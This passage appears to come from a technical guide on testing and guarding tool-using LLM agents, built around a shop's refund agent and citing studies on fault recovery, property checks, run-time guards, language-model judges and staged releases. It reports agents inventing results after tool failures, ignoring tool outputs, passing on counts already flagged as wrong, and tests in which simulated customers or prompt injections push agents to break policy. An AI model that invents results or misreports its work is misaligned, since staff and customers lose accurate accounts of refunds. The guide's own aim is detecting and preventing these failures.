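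In other experiments, however, larger models handled faults better. Kaynar and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the larger one was correct in 33.0% of faulted runs, compared with 18.9% for the smaller. Some of that gain probably comes from the larger model being better at the tasks in general. Zhu and colleagues compared six open models and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The six models came from several companies, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

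Larger models therefore often recover better, but not reliably enough for the shop to buy one instead of fixing its harness. Greater ability helps least when the reply gives no sign of a fault. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records in a catalogue that silently ignored or misread part of the request. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs, and three versions of the much more capable GPT-5.6 did so in 70.2%. Newer models have come out since, so the shop should run its own scenarios on the one it plans to use.

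### Remedies compared

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. In ToolMaze, a prompt that described possible failures and ways around them raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under faults from 22% to 42%. Its success rate without faults was 77%. Kaynar and colleagues tried a shorter instruction to report missing data and never invent a value. The share of runs with invented results fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't fall when the data was partial, because the agent hadn't detected that anything was missing.

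*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares ways for an agent to recover from failures on 100 synthetic tasks. Full re-planning, where the agent drops its plan and makes a new one, succeeded 93.8% of the time, no better than plain retries at 94.5%. The paper's own method classifies the failure and then picks a response, such as repairing an argument or fetching fresh data, and it succeeded 98.8% of the time. It also did best when each method had only one recovery attempt, succeeding 94.0% of the time compared with 88.2% for re-planning and 85.3% for retries, so extra attempts don't explain the gain.

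That supports sorting failures before responding to them, as the shop's harness does. But the main test used fixed rules in place of a live model, and the researchers designed both the faults and the responses. When they added a live model, all three methods succeeded in all 90 runs, so that test didn't show which was better. The researchers also warn against automatic recovery for actions that can't be undone.

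Little evidence supports reflection, where the model reviews its own failed attempt before trying again. In Gupta's test, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults the gap could be chance, but the result gives no reason to pay for the extra calls. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, gave two DeepSeek models extended reasoning on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. Together the models completed 27 of 160 runs, the same number as without extended reasoning. Some reasoning still helps, since invented results rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before they acted.

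Independent verification works only if it brings new evidence. Dip and colleagues tested this by having the harness send extra queries whose answers must add up. In the shop's terms, the refunds for item 2 plus the refunds for everything else must equal all the refunds on the order. If the service ignores the item number, the sum comes out wrong. They then had a second model judge each result, with or without those extra answers, and either advise the agent or block the result. The table shows how often the agent still gave a wrong count:

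| What the judge saw | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks on the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The result only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The result and the extra answers | 71.2% | 6.1% |

When given the evidence, the judge flagged most of the faulty results, but agents told about a flagged count still reported it 77% of the time. When the harness instead withheld any count that failed the check, without using a judge, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. For GPT-5.6, they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. When the same check only produced a warning, 70.1% of the open models' answers were wrong. Adding permission to answer "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% by model.

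Warnings helped more in Panthi and Abdelfattah's study, where they raised completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when the warnings no longer listed other tools to try. The two studies' results may differ because ToolMaze often has another tool that can do the job, whereas in Dip and colleagues' catalogue the agent mostly had to admit that it couldn't complete the task. A second model that reviewed each call before it ran added only 3.75 points and cost about 70 times as much as the warnings. However, the warnings depend on recognising the fault, and the detector found only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents, including 22% of those hidden inside plausible text.

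Kaynar and colleagues' monitor combines checks in code with a stronger model that watches the agent after an error. It raised the share of correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of invented ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Partial data was again the hardest case, with invented results falling only from 38% to 32%. If the agent receives only half the rows and sums them, the total matches the rows it received, so a check against those rows finds no error.

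For the refund agent, the most useful evidence is in the payment service's records. After each reported refund, the harness can look up the refund there and withhold the confirmation from the model until the entry appears. This check requires one extra call and can be tested with the scenario in which the service reports a refund it never made.

Dip and colleagues' method avoids wrong answers mainly by declining to answer, and it rarely finds the right one. With faults in a quarter of tasks, it answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 25% without the method. Withholding answers leaves more work for staff. Plain retries did better on faults that cleared within a call or two, so the harness should retry the read before withholding an answer. On tasks without faults, the agents answered 84.9% correctly with or without the method.

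## Checking outputs and actions against expected properties

The shop can withhold a wrong result only if someone has written down what a correct one looks like. A property, in programming, is a statement that must hold for every run. The shop's three rules are properties, but they miss many errors.

### Five levels of checking

Each row of this table adds a check on the refund for the broken $30 item and shows an error that all the checks in earlier rows would miss.

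| Level | What must hold | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The refund call has an order number, an item number and a numeric amount | An amount written as "thirty dollars" |
| Allowed values | The item is on the order, and the amount is above zero and at most $80 | A refund of $3,000 |
| Agreement with tool results | The amount matches the price from the lookup, and the email matches the payment service's reply | A $50 refund for the $30 item |
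| Order of actions | The payment service confirms the refund before the email goes out | An email sent too early, even if the refund then succeeds |
| Final state | The payment service lists one $30 refund for item 2, and nothing else has changed | A second payment caused by the payment library's own retries, which the trace doesn't show |

The other levels of checking are still needed alongside the final state, because reading a record doesn't change it. An agent that opened a stranger's order before finding the right one would pass a check of the final state alone. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the agent's calls as well. Its simulated customers repeatedly try to persuade a retail agent to break its policy. A run fails if the agent uses a forbidden tool or if the final database differs from the expected one. Details such as the refund's destination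 must match exactly. A language model compares only certain free-text fields, such as the reason on a support ticket, which an agent can word in many ways.

Disagreement with a tool result is easy to overlook because the answer still reads well. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many benchmarks give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score, since neither contains the right answer. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, separates these errors. The benchmark has 750 questions that need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model might remember, so the answer shows which of the two the model used. Here are five of the 19 models:

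| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. That model also called a tool on 98% of 250 other questions that didn't need one, so frequent calls don't show that a model uses tools carefully. Models ignored tool results most often in finance, perhaps because their training data included plausible share prices. A small shop's prices are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the refund agent should make this error less often. Each test was also a single question with one chance to call a tool,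 and several of the models now have successors.

The shop can write code to prevent both errors. The harness can block a refund until the lookup for that order has succeeded, and it can fill in the amount in the email from the payment service's reply.

### The three rules as exact checks

To turn a rule into a check, the programmer has to settle details that the original sentence leaves open:

- For every order, all refunds together, including those in progress, come to no more than the customer paid after discounts.
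- For every item on every order, the payment service lists at most one refund that hasn't failed, whoever issued it.
- For every email, each recipient, including hidden copies, is the address that the order service holds for that order.

A double refund of the $30 item totals $60, which is within the cap, so only the once-per-item check fails. If the shop had written down only the cap, its tests would have passed despite the double refund.

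A programmer can look for other gaps by making one change at a time to a correct run, such as repeating a step, dropping one, swapping two or changing a value. If a harmful change passes every check, a property is missing.

| Alteration | Under the three rules | Property to add |
|---|---|---|
| Refund item 2 twice | Fails | None |
| Refund $50 for item 2 | Passes | The amount is what the customer paid for the item |
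| Refund item 1 at its own price | Passes | The item is the one in the complaint |
| Send the email without the refund | Passes | An email confirms only a refund that the payment service lists |
| Send the email before the refund | Passes | The refund comes first |
| Do nothing | Passes | Every ticket ends in a refund, a refusal with a reason, or a handover to staff |

Code can check all of these except whether the item is the one in the complaint, which depends on what the customer wrote.

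The shop should also test its properties on old tickets that staff handled correctly. A failure suggests a property is too strict. For example, if a customer bought two identical mugs, the order may list them as one item with a quantity of two. If both arrive broken, the once-per-item check blocks a legitimate second refund. The check should count individual mugs.

### Property-based testing

A hand-written test covers one case that its author thought of. Property-based testing checks a property on many generated cases. For the cap on refunds, it works like this:

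1. Generate a valid case. The test draws an order with one to five items, random prices and sometimes a voucher.
2. Run the code. The harness calculates a refund for every item and sends it to an imitation payment service that accepts any amount.
3. Check the property. The refunds must not add up to more than the customer paid.
4. Shrink any failure. The test removes items and lowers prices, runs each smaller case, and keeps it if it still fails.

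Suppose the first failure is an order of four items with a $17.35 voucher. Shrinking reduces it to one item at $0.01 with a $0.01 voucher. The customer paid nothing and the code tried to refund a cent, so the programmer can see at once that the code ignores vouchers. The shop's usual $80 example would not have revealed the bug because it has no voucher.

Libraries automate much of this testing. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes Hypothesis, a Python library that draws 100 cases by default and automatically shrinks failing cases to simpler ones. A hundred random cases can easily miss a rare fault, so the programmer should make awkward orders, such as those with free items or full-value vouchers, more common in the tests than in real life. The cases must still be valid, because a failure on an order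 that the shop could never accept is a false alarm.

The method also works for sequences of calls. The test draws a list of steps, such as opening a ticket, requesting a refund, losing a confirmation, restarting the harness or letting a week pass. A scripted model makes the requests, and the test checks every property after each step. These five kinds of step allow 15,625 different six-step sequences, far more than anyone would write by hand.

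Suppose a programmer keeps the list of refunded items in memory to avoid a call to the payment service. A sequence of 14 steps fails, and the test removes steps until four remain: refund item 2, restart the harness, let a week pass, and refund item 2 again. The restart erased the list, and by the end of the week the payment service had deleted the idempotency key that would have stopped the second payment. If either the restart or the delay had been missing, the second refund would have been blocked, so tests of each event alone would have passed.

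Property-based testing is harder when the agent runs on a real model. Each case requires a full run, and during shrinking, a smaller case that can trigger the failure may pass by luck and be wrongly discarded. The shop can still generate tickets for the real model, but it has to run each one more than once.

### Metamorphic relations

Some tasks, such as writing a polite reply to an angry customer, have no single correct answer. Even when one exists, finding it for thousands of generated tickets would take staff a long time. A metamorphic relation avoids the need for a known answer by comparing two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. Naziri and colleagues give an example from a job scheduler, whose manual defines `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0` as the same schedule. A test can require both to produce the same times without a list of the correct times.

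| Change to the refund ticket or order | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Reword the complaint | Same item and amount |
| List the order's two items the other way round | Same item and amount |
| Change the customer's name | Same item and amount |
| Double every price | Same item, twice the amount |
| Add a request to use a new email address | Email still goes to the address on the order |

An agent can be consistently wrong, so one relation isn't enough. An agent that always refunds the second item in the list would pass the rewording test for the $30 item but fail when the items swap places.

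A reworded ticket also has to mean the same thing as the original. "Arrived broken" and "stopped working" may fall under different shop policies, in which case the agent is right to treat them differently. Because the model's choices vary between runs, a difference in one pair could be chance, so the shop should compare how often each version succeeds over many runs.

### Blocking an action at run time

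When a check fails in a test, a programmer loses some time. At run time, the harness can apply the check to a proposed call and block it before any payment goes through. The same code can often be used in both settings. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applied one checker to 2,975 recorded tool calls, once after the run and once as if before each call, and the two sets of decisions were identical.

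Some properties need rewriting for use at run time. Before a refund, the harness has to check that the earlier refunds plus the proposed one stay within the cap. If two runs handle the same order at once, both may find no earlier refund, so the harness has to record each refund as in progress before sending it. A property that requires something to happen eventually, such as a reply to every ticket, can't block any single call, so the harness has to check it when the run ends.

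*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for run-time rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In the shop, the trigger could be a refund call, the condition could be that the item has already been refunded, and the response could be to stop. Other possible responses are to ask a person, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

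Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests. It tried to run code 422 times, and their hand-written rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. With a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 ms, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the rules would probably catch fewer unforeseen ones.

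Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, adds rules about the order of actions and the current records. For example, an agent may open an order only after it has identified a customer, and the order must belong to that customer. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks each call while the model is producing it. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to produce another. Kamath and colleagues compared several guards on *τ-bench* with the open model Qwen3-32B:

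| Guard | Retail runs that followed the policy | Retail tasks completed within the policy | Average time per task, retail and airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The 100% follows largely from Agent-C's design, which blocks any call that breaks a rule. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because it shows that a guard can steer an agent towards a permitted route. With the same model, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

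*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its checker's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules, using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. The checker takes its facts from the shop's records, never from the model's claims, and refuses a call if any fact it needs is missing. In simulated customer service with five Qwen models, agents without the checker carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, while agents with it carried out none. The success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker refused calls without giving a reason, and to 70.9% when it gave one, though the drop to 70.9% could be due to chance. Of the 1,702 calls that the checker stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the original policy, so about one in ten blocks was unnecessary under that policy.

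A guard can also look effective because it blocks nearly everything. In a second test, which allowed no changes to records, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of that test, legitimate tasks rarely required changes and succeeded as often as before. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore score agents on matched pairs of tasks, giving credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to the agent's success on similar legitimate requests.

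General-purpose rules tend to cause more false blocks than rules written for one business. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Rules rarely add enough delay to justify leaving them out. In *Sapien* (2026), a check takes less than 1 ms, and the proxy and logging around it add about 15 to 45 ms.

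### When a language model has to judge

A language-model judge is justified when a decision depends on what someone wrote and no record contains the answer. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that about two-thirds of the requirements in a simulated airline's policy concern procedure, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking. It compared a judge that reads the conversation with code that sees only the call's arguments. With neither check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 72% of 50 tasks correctly in all four attempts. The judge raised this to 78%, while the code lowered it to 58% by blocking legitimate changes. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, the researchers hid the conversation from the judge, and none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

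The shop can often avoid using a judge by collecting the answer as data. A form could ask the customer to select the broken item, and a button could record their agreement to a $30 refund. LeanGuard's design uses such a confirmation, which is valid once and only for the exact action shown. A judge is still useful for checking free text, such as making sure an email doesn't promise a second refund. LeanGuard can't stop that kind of harm because it checks only tool calls.

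The shop can measure a judge's errors by having staff label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include planted errors, since real ones may be too rare. The shop should calculate separate rates for misses and false alarms. For example, if staff label 20 of 200 runs as wrong, and the judge catches 18 of those but also flags nine of the 180 good runs, it misses 10% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of good runs.

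Errors are much rarer in real use than in the sample, so a larger share of the judge's alarms would be false. If one ticket in 200 goes wrong, 10,000 tickets contain 50 errors. At those rates, the judge would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 498 good runs, so only 8% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm sends the ticket to staff, but not if it means refusing the customer.

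Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human labels. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In ToolFailBench, two judges and a rule-based program labelled every answer. On needless tool calls, raw agreement was 95%, but a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.23, because such calls were rare and raters who nearly always answered "no" would often agree by chance.

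Judges may also favour models from their own family. Soni checked for this by comparing a Qwen judge with one from another company. The Qwen judge was about six points stricter than the other judge on both Qwen and non-Qwen models, which suggests no favouritism. Sankar and colleagues had one of their tested models judge every run, including its own. When they audited 88 runs that it had flagged under LeanGuard, they found verdicts that did not take the records into account. For example, it had flagged 18 roaming activations that were allowed because the phone was abroad.

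Exact rules also mislabel some free text. In ToolFailBench, the two judges together overruled the program on 8.4% of labels. The program could mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrased the value differently. A team that uses both rules and judges should have a person review the cases where they disagree.

### Who writes the properties

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the business, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties, write tests and investigate the failures. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled after a model had filtered out the lowest-scoring fifth. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. Of the 21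 reports that a model had given full marks, 18 were real bugs.

The agent found one real bug in a function that should split a collection of entries into chunks. It tested whether the chunks could be put back together, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk. Other reports were wrong because the agent had misread the developers' intentions. In the web library Requests, it assumed that an object built on Python's dictionary type should behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to.

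Naziri and colleagues tested the same tool on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. They examined 30 of its 627 distinct test failures, and nine (30%) were real. Of 30 failures from a simpler tool, which doesn't run or correct its own tests, four were real. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 56% in the earlier study, because the agent there had already discarded the failures it classified as false alarms.

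Filtering also made a large difference in a separate search for bugs. A model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs reported, developers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet answered on 68. Others had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and the other 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The rest were wrong results, which a test can't detect without a property to check them against.

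The program's documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests. This suggests that the shop should write down its full refund policy before it asks a model for properties, or the model will guess at whatever is missing. Someone who knows the policy should then approve each property, written in plain language. The model can write the generators and the code.

Model-written rules need the same review before they block real actions. The AgentSpec rules that Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write stopped 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples. A rule meant to prevent the household robot from spilling things banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

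### Wrong and incomplete properties

Passing every check can give false assurance, because the checks themselves may be wrong. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order. A program that loses half the numbers would pass, so the test must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

LeanGuard's formal proofs show that the checker applies its rules correctly, but Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs can't reveal a wrong or missing rule. Kamath and colleagues' paper seems to contain an example. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published check accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so by itself it would allow a refund to a stranger's card. Their agents could score 100% on following the rules without anyone noticing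 the gap.

As the objection says, a pass means only that the run satisfied the written properties. That isn't a reason to do without them, since a shop with no once-per-item check would miss the double refund as well. But the shop should test its properties as it tests its code, checking that each one rejects at least one deliberately broken run and accepts the old tickets that staff handled well. Someone besides the person who wrote the refund code should help write its properties, because otherwise that person's misunderstanding of the policy would appear in both.

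Reviewers should also check which cases a test leaves out. In one of Naziri and colleagues' sessions, the agent found and reported a failure in the machine-learning library PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so that test would have passed. The shop should have its tests record every kind of input they exclude and why.

Some errors won't violate any of the written properties. The shop can look for these in evidence that doesn't depend on its checks, such as customer complaints and bank statements. Once a month, somebody can match every refund on the bank statement to a ticket and read a random sample of those tickets in full. Each error they find should lead to a new property and a new test.

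## Deciding whether a change is safe to release

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three small changes in the software around the model:

| Released | Change | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
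| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug cleared it on every later turn | It forgot things and repeated itself | 10 April |
| 16 April | A prompt line limiting the length of replies | One evaluation fell by 3% | 20 April |

Anthropic had tested all three. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Several weeks of testing had found no regressions (behaviour that was correct before a change and wrong after it) from the prompt line, but a broader set of tests later showed the 3% drop.

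### What counts as a change

Pinning a part of the agent means fixing its exact version, so it changes only when the shop decides. For files, the shop can save a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The exact tests take seconds, so they should run on every edit. The last column lists what else each change needs.

| What can change | What to pin or save | Further testing |
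|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | Dated version name, temperature, reasoning effort | All repeated runs, compared with the old version |
| Prompt or refund policy | The full text | All repeated runs, compared with the old version |
| Tool description | Digest of the name, description and arguments | Repeated runs of tickets that use the tool |
| Harness code | The exact revision | Fault tests if it affects retries; repeated runs if it changes what the model reads |
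| Dependency, such as the payment library | Exact version and digest | Fault tests |
| Sandbox image | Digest of the image | Boundary tests |
| Allow-list entry | The whole list | Boundary tests and a permission review |
| Credential scope | Each key's permissions | Boundary tests and a permission review |
| Remote service | Host name, interface version and sample replies | Contract tests every night |

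A programmer may not realise that a code change affects what the model reads, as Anthropic's bug shows. The shop can check by running saved conversations through the old and new harness and comparing the text each would send to the model. If the text differs, the change needs repeated runs. The saved conversations should include awkward cases, such as a customer who replies after two hours.

A better model needs the same testing as any other. Rabanser and colleagues point out that greater capability doesn't automatically make an agent more reliable, and a new model can do better on average while failing tickets that the old one handled.

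The shop should save all these versions in one file under a release number, and the harness should write that number into every trace. Staff can then tell which release issued a wrong refund. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends documenting how a team evaluated each model update and whether it accepted the update or rolled it back.

### Changes that nobody announces

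Using a dated model name does not guarantee consistent behavior, because the provider still controls the servers. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 case in which errors in Anthropic's systems misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface. In their small test, code from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

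Continuous monitoring can be cheap. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in return, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 model services found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks on one model costs about 14 cents. However, only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that searches for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, then monitors those answers. Neither method measures whether refunds have got worse, so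 an alarm should trigger the repeated runs.

Tools can change in the same way. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. About half had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover. The registry also doesn't record the tools' definitions. Kraishan recommends pinning the host and the package digest and alerting the user to any difference. In the shop, the proxy would already block a new host.

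A pinned package can still behave differently if it relies on an outside service. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks, and seven changed their responses although their version pins hadn't changed. When a team approves a tool, their method saves its replies to a set of test requests. It later repeats a random sample of those requests and compares the replies, ignoring details such as timestamps. The shop could run this check every hour with an old order and an old refund. The check can't detect a change that none of the saved requests triggers, or a hidden side effect, such as a tool copying customers' addresses elsewhere.

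### Reviewing wider permissions

An update can keep every old call working and still give the agent new powers. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a user's computer, added an argument that lets the agent choose which program interprets a command. A safety rule written for one interpreter might not stop a harmful command in another. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports 580 tool changes that kept old calls valid, across 39 server packages. In 412 of them, the tool began to accept a field or value it had previously rejected. Many of these were harmless, but at least 76 affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs. Most of the important changes came from a few servers, so these figures don't give a rate for MCP as a whole.

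Users may never learn that an update lets a tool accept more inputs. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect to MCP tools or scan them. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted users to approve a tool again after such an update, and the documentation for the other two did not describe such a prompt.

Asking about every change also creates more review work. Over 21 months of releases, asking whenever a tool's arguments changed would have produced 1,197 questions. Asking only about changes that widened something, or that the software couldn't assess, would have produced 645. Including changes to descriptions would have raised the total to 2,004. The refund agent has only five tools, so the shop can review every change to a definition, including changes to the wording that the model reads.

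Suppose the payment service adds an optional `destination` field that lets a refund go to a different card. The shop's old calls still work and its tests still pass, but the worst single call in the tool inventory used to be refunding the customer too much, and now it is paying a stranger. The harness should block any new field until a person has reviewed and approved it.

The same review should cover the allow-list and the agent's credentials. For each wider permission, the request should state:

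- the old and new permission, side by side;
- the task that fails without it;
- the worst single call it would allow;
- who asked for it, and which other person approved it;
- the date when it expires unless somebody renews it.

For example, a programmer might ask to widen the allow-list's payment entry from `/refunds` to every path on the host because a new report needs the list of charges. The reviewer can instead approve GET requests to `/charges` with a separate read-only key. A change that narrows a permission doesn't need this review, but it needs testing because the agent may stop working. Every few months, somebody should compare the allow-list with the proxy's log and remove entries that nothing has used.

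### Releasing in stages

Each stage of a release exposes the new version to more realistic conditions than the last:

1. Run the exact tests on every edit.
2. Run the agent many times on simulated tickets, with imitation services.
3. Run the old version on the same tickets and compare the results.
4. Give the new version real tickets, but send its payments and emails to the imitation services.
5. Let it handle a small share of tickets for real.
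6. Extend it to all tickets, and keep the old version ready.

A failure at any stage should block the release automatically until someone has reviewed it. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each kind of risk, so that good results on one can't offset a serious failure on another. The shop might require correct refunds on at least 95% of ordinary tickets and no emails to a wrong address. It should set these limits before seeing the results. Chishti and colleagues concede that they chose their own thresholds by intuition and that how to choose them well is still an open question.

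In stage 4, the old version or a member of staff still handles the customer. The harness must save the order and its earlier refunds first, or the new version will find the item already refunded and refuse. The harness should use read-only keys so that a programming mistake can't make real payments during the trial. Staff then examine each ticket where the two versions disagree, because either could be wrong.

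For stage 5, suppose the shop handles 10,000 tickets a day and gives the new version 1% of them. A fault that affects one ticket in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. The shop should assign whole orders to one version, so that two tickets about the same item don't go to different versions. It should also cap the new version's total refunds each day and decide in advance which events will stop the trial. Some faults take time to appear, such as a bank rejecting a refund days later, so the trial shouldn't end early just because it has handled many tickets. After its own problems, Anthropic added gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

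Rolling back restores the old software, but it doesn't recover money or unsend emails. The old version must be able to read records written by the new one, including any refund still marked "sending", or it may pay that refund again. When the team rolls back, it should also withdraw any permission added for the new version. If the model provider has retired the old model, or the payment service has changed, the shop may have no working version to roll back to, so staff must be ready to take over the tickets. The team should rehearse the rollback and time it.

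### How many runs are enough

A short series of successes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent handles 90% of tickets correctly and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%, so a team that required eight clean runs would approve this agent almost half the time. Gupta notes that repeated runs often aren't independent, in which case this formula is only approximate.

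Ideally, testing finds no serious violations, such as an email to a stranger. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is then the rate p at which a series of clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 clean runs, (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%, or 100 violations a day at 10,000 tickets a day. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to one violation a day would take about 30,000 clean runs. Few teams can test that much, so the harness should enforce the address rule itself.

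Comparing two versions takes more runs than people tend to expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new success rates. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs.

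| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 70 |
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |

With only 50 runs per version, the shop would detect the fall to 90% about 16% of the time, so finding "no significant difference" wouldn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. It is better to choose the largest fall the shop would accept, such as two percentage points, and release only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. If both versions really succeed 95% of the time, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,860 independent runs of each.

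Running both versions on the same tickets can reduce the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them ticket by ticket, because some tickets are hard for both. Suppose that, of 430 tickets, 30 succeed only with the old version, 8 succeed only with the new one, and the rest have the same result with both. The new version's success rate is then 5.1 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 7.9 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen the interval to 1.6–8.6 points. The 30 tickets that failed only with the new version are also the ones to read first.

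Miller's intervals use a normal approximation, which suits large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. When there are no failures, the approximation wrongly estimates an error of zero. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that uses Wilson intervals and Fisher's exact test, which work better for small counts. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, since the shop would then be testing a different agent from the one it releases.

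An overall score can hide a fall in one kind of ticket. *CASPER* (2026) supports judging regressions by groups of related cases, because a single failure may be chance and one average is too coarse. But if the shop tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a programming library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons. The shop can limit the problem by letting only a few groups block a release, such as repeat claims and expensive orders, and running more tests when the score falls in any other group.

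### Repeats of one ticket

Running one ticket 300 times shows how reliably the agent handles that ticket, but it provides little evidence about how the agent would handle a different one, such as a customer returning two identical mugs.

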